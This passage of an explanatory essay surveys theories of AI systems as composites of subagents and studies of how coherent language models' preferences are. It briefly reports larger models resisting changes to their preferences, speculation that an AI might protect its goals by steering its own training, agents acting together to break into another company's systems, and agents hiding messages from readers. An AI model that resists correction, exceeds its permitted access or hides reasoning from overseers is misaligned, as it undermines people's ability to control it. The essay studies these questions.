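E[*u*(*o*)], with *w* drawn from *ζ*(*d*) and *o* from *G*(*d*, *w*)

where E is the average over the possible results, and *ζ*(*d*) gives the probabilities that the agent assigns to states of the world if it makes decision *d*. To test a group, we treat its members' combined choices as one decision and count everyone outside it as part of the world.

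In Kosoy's example, two agents each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose to flip. Taken separately, each can have intent. Suppose the first wants the results to match and believes that the second can anticipate its choice. If it picks heads or tails, it expects the second to pick the opposite, so the results would never match. If it flips, it expects the second to flip too, which gives an even chance of a match, so flipping is its best choice. The second agent may want the results to differ and expect the first to match any pick of heads or tails, which makes flipping best for it as well.

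The pair has no intent. Together, the two flips make all four results equally likely, so their value to the pair is

[*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)] / 4

where HT means heads for the first agent and tails for the second. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so whatever the pair wanted, it could have done at least as well by choosing one of the four results directly. No utility function makes the two flips its single best option. If both agents had instead chosen heads, we could say that the pair wanted two heads, and it would have intent too.

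This gives a precise sense in which a collection of agents may or may not be an agent, which Kulveit had admitted he lacked. However, it tests whether we can ascribe beliefs and goals to the collection, whereas Dennett's test is whether doing so is useful. The beliefs in the example are rather strange, and with enough freedom to invent beliefs we could find intent in a great deal of behaviour. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic. It covers a single decision, and she thinks a full theory would first need a better account of individual agents.

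### Alice, Bob and the cake

Ngo's coalitional agency starts from a different problem, which is how to combine several rational agents into one. The standard model of a rational agent is an expected utility maximiser, which assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and picks the action with the highest average utility. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, a combination of such agents must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

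Ngo asks what this means for Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get, with every extra cake worth as much as the last. Say there are 10 cakes and Alice gets *x* of them. If the combined agent gives Alice's utility a weight of *p* and Bob's a weight of *q*, its own utility is

*px* + *q*(10 − *x*) = 10*q* + (*p* − *q*)*x*

It gives all the cakes to Alice if *p* is larger and to Bob if *q* is larger. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to take everything from one of them.

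Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cakes, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a lottery to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also have a reason to break the agreement. And the combined agent has to find out what its members want, which gives them an opportunity to lie. Ngo concludes that a weighted sum leaves no way to protect Alice's and Bob's separate interests once they have merged. They could do better with a procedure in which neither gains by cheating, such as one cutting the cake and the other choosing.

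### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo proposes that the subagents of a larger agent use a different procedure for each part of a decision.

The subagents would settle questions of fact in a prediction market, buying shares in claims they think are underpriced and selling shares in claims they think are overpriced. They lose money when they are wrong, which discourages exaggeration. Averaging their estimates would encourage it. For example, a subagent that thinks the chance of rain is 60% and expects another to report 40% could report 80% to bring the average to 60%. A market also lets subagents specialise, since one that knows only about weather can trade only on weather.

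The subagents would choose actions by auction. Someone who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by betting on any part of it, but making it succeed requires control of the whole plan. Subagents would therefore bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. One that expected a reward of 8 would bid no more than 8, so it would have no reason to overstate the reward it expected. Researchers had already studied this kind of auction in the theory of bounded rational inductive agents. Filan noted that it works partly because every bidder keeps receiving some money, so even an unlucky one eventually gets another try.

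Values can't be proved right or wrong by events, as predictions can, so Ngo suggests that subagents vote on them, with one ballot drawn at random to decide the outcome. Suppose two subagents with equal votes are planning a holiday, and one wants mountains while the other wants the sea. Each values its favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a lake at 0.8. If they vote for their favourites, each can expect 0.5, but if both switch to the lake, each gets 0.8. The method therefore rewards compromise, but Ngo acknowledges that it also rewards threats, since a subagent can win concessions by starting from an extreme position.

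A procedure doesn't obviously have beliefs or goals, even if everyone who takes part in it does. Ngo proposes treating the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. He conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this arrangement. As evidence, he cites work by Andrew Critch on agents that disagree about the future. According to Critch, they should bet their influence over the combined agent on their predictions, so that those who turn out to be right gain control. Ngo describes the whole proposal as vague and tentative.

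### Objections to coalitional agency

One commenter argued that Ngo had misjudged the case of Alice and Bob. If each extra cake is worth as much as the last, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply, both should agree to give all the cakes to whoever turns out to be cheaper. Each would get nothing half the time but more than twice as many cakes the other half. If extra cakes are worth less, the weighted sum still divides them sensibly. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their number of cakes, equal weights give them five each.

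Ngo accepted all this but thought the agreement would collapse under slightly more realistic conditions. Alice and Bob would both have reason to lie about their costs, and either would have reason to leave after learning that no more cake was coming. An outsider could also interfere. If a friend of Alice's offered the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice ate them, it would be unclear whether Bob's resources should help buy them. Under the standard theory, such problems are messy details, but Ngo took them as signs that the theory was missing something.

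Another commenter argued that two merging AIs should want an agreement that couldn't be improved for one without harming the other. The agreements that achieve this produce an expected utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. This is a strong objection if the AIs can foresee every choice they will face, but Ngo's case for procedures depends on them being unable to. An agreement about how to decide still works when something unexpected comes up, even if it isn't the best agreement for the situations they foresaw.

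A longer critique disputed the claim that agents consist of subagents. Taken literally, the claim leads to an infinite regress, because each subagent would need its own subagents. A basic chess program is also a counterexample, since it is an agent but none of its parts are. Ngo replied that the division stops at subagents whose tasks are so simple that planning hardly matters. Such a subagent might exist only to pick up a cup within the next second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He doesn't mind calling it a utility maximiser, because its goal is so limited in scope and time.

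Ngo defended the larger claim by arguing that planning has limits. A chess program that can calculate far enough ahead may safely ignore ordinary chess wisdom, but an agent in the real world can't plan well enough to ignore such rules of thumb. When one part of the agent proposes a clever plan, another part should therefore be able to object that such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the mistake. Ngo expects coalitions and ideal utility maximisers to behave alike at the limit of perfect planning, which he places well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

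The critic found Ngo's model fairly plausible if Ngo was claiming only that coalitions are a good way to build something that behaves approximately like an agent with beliefs and goals. Ngo said he was claiming more, because nobody yet knows what it means to behave approximately like such an agent while still learning new concepts. The critic later lost some confidence in the standard theory but remained unconvinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

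The critique also cited machine learning practice, including the claim that mixture-of-experts models weren't worth the resources they used. These models have since become common, but that doesn't help Ngo much, because their experts have no separate objectives. The chess program is a better objection, and Ngo's reply limits his theory to agents that have to form new concepts. An AGI would presumably have to do this, so the theory could still apply to it. But Ngo's argument shows at most that an AGI would need several ways of judging a plan, which Herd could describe as components with different tendencies.

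### Agents as probability distributions

The most developed mathematics of this kind comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They borrow from active inference the idea that an agent's goals are the outcomes it predicts. An agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the utility it gets from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Agents *P*₁ to *P*ₙ combine by the rule

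*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ

where the weights *β* add up to one and *Z* makes the probabilities do the same. The result is another probability distribution and so another agent, which can join a larger group. This meets Kulveit's first requirement exactly.

A subagent benefits from joining a group if it expects more utility under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose two subagents choose a drink, and both give tea a probability of 90%. The first gives coffee 9% and juice 1%, and the second gives coffee 1% and juice 9%. With equal weights, the rule gives tea 93.75% and the other drinks about 3.1% each. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318. If they simply averaged their probabilities, tea would stay at 90%, the other drinks would get 5% each, and each subagent's expected utility would fall to −0.445.

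Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can't make some members better off without making at least one worse off. Their own rule can benefit everyone, but only when there are at least three outcomes, and for some sets of agents no choice of weights benefits them all. They also showed that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a worker might do well in a productive team at the expense of the part of them that wants to sleep. The theory can therefore represent some conflicts between levels, though it isn't clear how it would represent a cult's wish to change its members.

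The measure of benefit is a little odd, because the tea drinkers gain from the group choosing their favourite more often, but either of them could have scored −0.105 alone by always choosing tea. The rule also assumes that everyone's true preferences are known, so it leaves out the lying and bargaining that led Ngo to markets and auctions. It amounts to a weighted sum of utilities, much like the one he rejected for Alice and Bob, except that the combined agent chooses at random in proportion to its probabilities instead of always picking the best outcome.

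Another of the theorems raises a more serious difficulty for the debate between Herd and Kulveit. It shows that any distribution that rules nothing out can be split into any number of different subagents. For example, a forecast that gives rain a 70% chance could be split into seven subagents. Requiring every subagent to benefit excludes some of these splits, including every split of a forecast with only two outcomes. But in general, being able to describe a model as a group of agents is no evidence that the description helps us predict anything.

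### What has reached real systems

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in Nintendo's games. People have reported that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile character. In the theory, giving more weight to a kind persona, Luigi, shifts the model's behaviour. If the overall behaviour has to stay almost the same, something must cancel that shift, which could be more weight on a persona with the opposite effect.

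In a special case of the theorem, there is one hostile persona, no kind persona loses weight, and the hostile one must gain. These conditions can't all hold. The weights add up to one, so if Luigi's rises and no other kind persona's falls, the hostile persona's must fall. The general version avoids this contradiction, but it allows other kind personas to lose weight instead, so a Waluigi isn't inevitable. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline, not as a claim about the mechanism inside any particular model.

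The combining rule is exactly the one developers already use when they combine several language models by taking a weighted average of their scores. Each model computes a score for every possible next token, and the averaged scores are then converted into probabilities. The mathematics correctly describes such a system whether or not we call its members agents.

Active inference has had a looser connection to real systems. Kulveit and his colleagues used it to compare language models with brains in a 2023 paper, which he discussed with Filan. They concluded that the models differed mainly in lacking a fast feedback loop between acting and perceiving.

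Engineers have developed simpler ways to represent agents inside agents. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) represents an agent as the probability of its actions given its context, and uses the same notation when one agent hands work to another and gets the result back. *MyAG* (2026) describes software in which an agent system can contain other complete agent systems. For instance, a developer can build one system for the web and one for files, then put both inside a third that finds a paper online and analyses it. The inner systems can keep their own memories between calls.

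These tools satisfy Kulveit's first requirement in practice, but they describe actions and connections, not the goals of any level. The theories that do represent beliefs or goals don't yet seem to have predicted the behaviour of a working AI system. Kulveit's group has begun experiments in which language models negotiate and combine their preferences, partly so that it can test a theory if it finds one.

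## Do the parts of a composite system merge into one agent?

An AGI that begins as a hierarchy of agents might become a single agent. Its developers could train the parts towards a shared goal, competition could eliminate arrangements that waste resources, or the parts could agree to merge because they would all gain.

Much of the debate is about whether a system without one consistent set of goals must lose something. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does, because a trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Agents that maximise a utility function can't be exploited this way, so many researchers have expected competition to favour them. But *Why Subagents?*, by John Wentworth, shows that an agent can avoid such cycles without having a utility function.

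### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth imagines someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. This person always refuses to swap pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse, whereas someone who thought the two were equally good would happily swap for free. The first person's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor consider the two equal.

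A two-member committee would behave this way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other only about mushroom, and each could veto any change. It accepts a trade only if at least one member gains and nobody loses. If the members also value money, nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a series of trades that ends with the original pizza and less money.

Wentworth also argued the reverse, that if an agent's preferences contain no cycles and there are finitely many options, some committee whose members each have a veto would make the same choices. The committee prefers B to A exactly when every member ranks B higher. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

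One could still try to describe this committee with a utility function by assigning pepperoni and mushroom the same utility and assuming a slight reluctance to swap. That stops working with more toppings. In a later example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change. Their utilities are as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
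| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other. Since the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, no utility function over toppings describes its preferences.

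Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Traders accept only deals they expect to benefit from, so they have something like a veto, and what the market will accept depends on who is rich. Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms, and Alice cares more about peppers. The market may accept 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms if Alice owns nearly everything, but refuse the same offer if Bob does, even though the market price is the same.

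### The gains from a contract

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that nobody can lead such a group through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off, but objected that the group passes up trades that together could benefit every member. Suppose an outsider offers two trades. In the first, Alice would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would be two peppers ahead and Bob would have broken even, and she could then have given him a pepper so that both gained. Soares expects sufficiently capable agents to find an arrangement like this because it gets them more of what they want.

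Wentworth came to agree, and four years after the original post he helped to write *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that members of a committee have an incentive to sign contracts that complete its preferences. John could agree to stop vetoing changes from mushroom to anchovy if David stops vetoing changes from anchovy to pepperoni. But simply giving up both vetoes may not be fair. Suppose they share 80 pizzas in a year, of which 60 start as mushroom with an offer to switch to anchovy, and 20 start as anchovy with an offer to switch to pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John's total utility falls from 140 to 120 while David's rises from 120 to 220.

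The solution is to randomise. David gives up his veto, and John draws lots so that he has a one in three chance of giving up his. On average, 20 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so the net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both men prefer.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
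|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 60 | 20 | 0 | 140 | 120 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| Randomised contract, on average | 40 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 140 |

The pair now has a utility function whichever way the draw goes. If John gives up his veto, they rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, they still won't swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction, but both rank below pepperoni and above cheese, so they can have the same utility. *Why Not Subagents?* generalises this. Whenever a group prefers B to A but can't rank a third option against either, some randomised contract moves probability from A to B. Once no such set of three options remains, the group's choices fit a utility function.

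### What the contract requires

The contract has to be binding because one of them will always wish he hadn't signed. If John's draw lets him keep his veto, David ends the year with 100, less than the 120 he would have had without a contract. If John loses his veto, John gets 120 instead of 140. Ngo saw the same weakness in a coin toss for Alice and Bob's cakes.

John and David must also agree about which offers are likely. If David expected hardly any offers of anchovy, he would think the contract a bad deal. Bets or insurance might solve this problem, but the argument doesn't cover them. The argument also assumes that there are finitely many options and that bargaining doesn't break down. One reader imagined John and David stranded on an island, hoping for a boat with room for one. Neither would willingly sign a contract that left him behind, and the one who died couldn't take part in the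 kind of later exchange that made the pizza contract fair.

The oddest assumption is that John and David judge each pizza offer only by whether they like the new topping better, without considering what they might later trade it for. Yet they plan carefully when they write the contract. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges the inconsistency and suggests that this combination could still describe a system whose designer or training sets its preferences in advance.

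The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down, replied that the result depends on the veto rule. An agent can instead look ahead and avoid any plan that leaves it with something worse than it could have had. Suppose it has mushroom and knows it will be offered anchovy, then pepperoni only if it accepts the anchovy. Under the veto rule it refuses the anchovy, so it is never offered pepperoni and keeps the mushroom. Under Thornley's rule it accepts the anchovy, because refusing would leave it with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. It can then keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni. Either way it avoids the loss without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two.

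An agent that can't look ahead doesn't know that it has missed the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. So the argument shows at most that a designer with foresight might complete the preferences of an agent that lacks foresight, not that a capable agent will complete its own.

Even then, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose the agent can't rank A and B, and there are two situations it might face. In one, choosing B would lead to an improved version of A, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A would lead to an improved version of B, so choosing B is a mistake. If the situations are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of a mistake is

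0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is, so a fixed preference gains nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, always choosing B cuts the chance of a mistake to 40%, but an agent that could look ahead would avoid mistakes altogether.

Some readers thought Thornley's agent would still end up with complete preferences. One argued that it fills a gap in its preferences each time it chooses between options it can't rank. Another argued that adding a simple tie-breaking rule would make it maximise a utility function. Neither argument shows that the agent would gain by adopting a permanent rule. Soares is probably right that capable agents won't keep passing up obvious gains, but they can collect those gains by following Thornley's rule, without merging their goals.

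Whether the parts of an AI system merge depends largely on who controls them. If one company runs both a planner and a reviewer that can block its work, the company can change the reviewer's veto or train the two on a shared reward, without any bargaining between them. If different companies own the parts, merging them requires an enforceable contract, and each company may prefer to keep its veto. Agents in a network with separate owners are therefore more likely to keep their own goals.

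Wentworth's result concerns choices, so it doesn't require a system to contain several agents. A single agent could make the same choices because it lacks information or hasn't had time to compare the options. Wentworth guessed that a complete map of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with one another, but his theorem doesn't imply this.

### Do goals become simpler?

Richard Ngo has argued that an AI's goals could merge for a different reason. He expects an AI to systematise its goals as it becomes more intelligent, which means reinterpreting many separate goals as cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a model trained to be accurate, polite and brief might come to treat all three as ways of satisfying users. If this continued indefinitely, the AI would become what Ngo calls a "squiggle-maximiser", which maximises one simple thing, perhaps something of no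 value to people.

Ngo's post *Coalitional agency*, which introduced his theory of cooperating and competing subagents, gives reasons why an AI might resist this. An agent will usually achieve less of what it wants now if its goals change, so it has a reason to protect them. But it can't keep them completely fixed, because learning changes the concepts they depend on. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven and who later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. They could drop the goal or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. Keeping it unchanged would mean basing every decision on what would be best if heaven existed after all.

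Ngo therefore expects a compromise between preserving goals and simplifying them. He models this as bargaining among the agent's existing goals, which act as subagents trying to protect themselves, and its wish for a more systematic set of goals. A goal that gained influence early might keep it after other parts of the agent became much more intelligent, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. Honouring old goals also becomes easier as an agent gains resources. On this view, a squiggle-maximiser appears only if the wish for simplicity has overwhelming bargaining power.

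Ngo admits that his assumptions are open to question. One is that the goals are aware enough of their situation to protect themselves, which he finds plausible for something like a whole worldview but less so for smaller parts. Another is that bargaining affects how the goals develop, although training may change a network whether or not its parts agree. Ngo thinks an AI could eventually influence its own training by choosing the data, controlling how it explores, or persuading people to train it differently.

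Agreements between goals also need to last, even though no outside party enforces them. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones, so agents might settle into a habit of keeping them. He calls all this speculative and vague. His point about changing concepts doesn't depend on subagents, since a single agent would face the same choice about heaven. His claim about bargaining is harder to accept, because it requires goals to behave like agents, and the evidence from trained models has so far pointed to traits and characters instead.

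### Specialists or one planner with tools?

A commenter on one of Kaj Sotala's posts about subagents agreed that an early AGI would probably consist of subagents, but thought that enough training might make them cohere, with the subagent that had the most stable goals winning out. Sotala accepted that training might remove outright contradictions, but he expected a part that designs nanotechnology and a part that reasons about other people to stay separate, because specialised parts are more efficient.

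Sotala also pointed to physical limits. According to one hypothesis, people take time over unfamiliar decisions because different memory networks have to take turns sending evidence through a few shared channels. Any mind with a lot of knowledge would have a similar problem if all of it had to pass through one place, so the mind would do better to process much of that knowledge separately.

The commenter replied that a person who uses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is one agent with a tool. An AI could similarly have a central planner that held the goal, chose a strategy and delegated tasks too small to need long-term planning. The commenter conceded that this design might be less efficient than more independent subagents, but thought it might pursue a stable goal more consistently.

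Sotala's reasons support specialised parts but don't show that those parts need their own goals. AI systems in 2026 often resemble the commenter's planner, though their helpers can also do a good deal of planning. Another commenter suggested that subagents could stay separate but become more coherent by running a prediction market like the one in Ngo's proposal and profiting from one another's inconsistencies. Such a market would unify the system's beliefs but not necessarily its goals.

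### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Researchers can test whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable. They have mostly tested single models, so their results are better evidence about possible parts inside a model than about teams of models.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models repeated choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

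*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences are.

The fit improved steadily with scale. Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled trios in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences. This is roughly what one would expect from Ngo's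 argument about protecting goals, though these were stated choices and not attempts to resist training.

### The hot mess

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had suggested nearly the opposite, that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent. He called people "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence.

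For a more objective test, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein also worked on, measured how models fail. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, because its answer never changes. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias and a variance of 16. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The study mostly used a version of this calculation suited to multiple-choice questions.

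Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

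As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

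Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

Critics disputed the conclusions the study drew from these measurements. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock, which always does the same thing, would be perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. The study shows that long attempts fail in varied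 ways, but a capable model could have a harmful goal, pursue it successfully nearly every time, and still score as incoherent on its few mistakes.

### How both results can be true

Mazeika and colleagues asked whether a model's average choices fit one ranking, while Hägele and colleagues asked whether its mistakes on a task resemble each other. A model's choices could fit one ranking even if its mistakes vary, just as a chess player can always want to win but lose in a different way each time.

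Averaging also hides variation that matters in a long task. A model that prefers one option 80% of the time has a clear preference that fits neatly into a ranking. But if it faces the same choice ten times and chooses independently each time, it will pick that option every time in only about 11% of runs. The forced choices also needed only a one-letter answer, which makes them more like the short, easy questions on which larger Qwen3 models became more coherent.

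Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. Later work has mostly tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found persist when the questions change.

### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step scale. A scale about conservation might run from protecting a small pond to protecting a whole river system. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should choose protecting the river system over another outcome at least as often as it chooses protecting the pond over that outcome.

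Across 16 model configurations, win rates rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of the ladders (series of options ordered from worse to better). Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could identify the better option but didn't favour it consistently in other comparisons. Preferences were least orderly on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree a great deal.

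Larger models didn't reliably do better. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.1% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 passed 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these figures to 74.3% and 58.6%. However, one tiny dip in win rate fails a whole ladder, while a model that doesn't respond to the differences between steps passes because its win rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average win rates were notably flat. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore reflect insensitivity to the steps. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning also made a statistically clear upward trend less common.

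Economic choices also give mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investments largely satisfied the standard conditions for having a utility function. They did worst on the condition that adding another option shouldn't change how they compare the existing ones. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, these answers reveal less about the models' own.

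### Preferences that don't motivate

An agent's preferences should affect what it does as well as what it says it would choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the others. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked high in some cases and low in others.

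Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work when asked, since a direct appeal for effort produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. They did worse work when success was tied to a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring the consequences altogether.

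This weakens the case for treating the fitted utilities as the goals of one unified agent. The utilities predict answers to questions about preferences very well and, according to Mazeika and colleagues, many open-ended choices, but they didn't predict how well the models worked. A model might try equally hard whatever the prize because it has a strong habit of doing good work, so the result doesn't show that it lacks goals.

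### One noisy ranking or several clear ones?

A model's choices might not fit a single ranking because it contains several. Suppose a third of a model's answers follow the ranking A, B, C, another third follow B, C, A, and the rest follow C, A, B. The model will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, even though every ranking is consistent. This cycle can arise when a ranking is drawn at random for each choice, but it never arises in a committee with vetoes.

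Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea by asking seven open-weight models to compare jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around one ranking couldn't explain how often such inconsistencies occurred. A mixture of up to five rankings predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

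Newer and larger models didn't always have fewer rankings. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had about two and Gemma 4 31B had one, but on jokes, Gemma 3 12B had one and Gemma 4 31B had about three.

Chawla and colleagues call the model a "parliament of thoughts", but they claim only that it behaves as if it had several rankings, not that each ranking corresponds to a mechanism inside it. In their factual tests, about three rankings were needed to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations. Two of them placed Denver third among 50 American cities, while the most common one placed it 41st. This disagreement reflects inconsistent knowledge about Denver rather than subagents with different goals, and some of the model's moral inconsistency could have a similar cause.

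A different test of moral choices found little sign of a mixture. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted one ranking of moral principles, though this was not true of any model in all 12 sets. Random draws from several consistent rankings explained the choices less well, and no model's choices fitted that pattern in most of its sets. The two studies used different models, dilemmas and statistical tests, so the number of rankings found may depend as much on the questions as on the model.

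## What changes for alignment if the system is composite?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as people intend, or as they would approve. Herd asked Kulveit whether the key question was still how to align whatever agent is at the top of the hierarchy. If so, a developer can ignore most of the debate about subagents and work on one model. Kulveit replied that the top layer, in his sense, need not be the more powerful one, and gave a university's Tea Appreciation Society as an example.

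### Two meanings of "top"

Herd seems to use "top" to mean the top of a chain of command, such as an orchestrator, while Kulveit uses it to mean the superagent. In the tea society, Herd's top would be the president and Kulveit's would be the society itself.

Suppose one member of the society is a chemist who plans to poison a rival. The society's goals are harmless (buying tea and holding tastings), but it has almost no influence over what its members do in their laboratories. Anyone who wanted to prevent the murder would have to think about the chemist. Likewise, aligning a superagent achieves little if it is weak and its members are strong.

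Herd is right when one agent decides what the others do, learns what they have done and can stop or reverse it. A coding agent comes close if its helpers report back to it and can't change anything without its approval. But a helper's report may leave out an important fact, and the agent in charge may be a weaker model that can't judge the advice it receives. Some groups have no agent in charge. Imas and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents meant to work separately during cybersecurity tests acted as a group and broke into another company's systems.

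Different descriptions of a composite system suggest different work for its developer. A developer who sees the system as one agent will train and test one model, and expect any system built from it to behave as well as the model does. One who sees parts without agency will choose what each part can read, remember and do, and record how the parts lead to a decision. One who sees many agents will also set their roles, incentives and rules for dealing with one another. A developer can do all three, but has to decide which to prioritise.

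### Goals in plain language

Herd's case for engineering the parts depends on the agent's use of ordinary language. He argued in 2023 that a language model agent receives its goals as sentences and does much of its thinking in them. A developer could list "avoid harming anyone" beside "increase sales", and the scaffold could put both back into the prompt as often as necessary. The agent could check its plans against the list and refer any that might violate it to a person. People could also read the agent's reasoning to see why it chose a plan.

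The approach would also require little extra work, because companies were going to build such agents anyway, and Herd thought that keeping an agent to a safety goal involved most of the same problems as keeping it to a business goal. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a separate philosophical case for agents that store their goals in a form people can read, arguing that this design makes the agents' behaviour predictable.

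Herd saw several weaknesses from the start. An agent might produce far more text than anyone could read, and training might teach it to hide messages in innocent-looking sentences. Its understanding of its goals could also drift as it learned.

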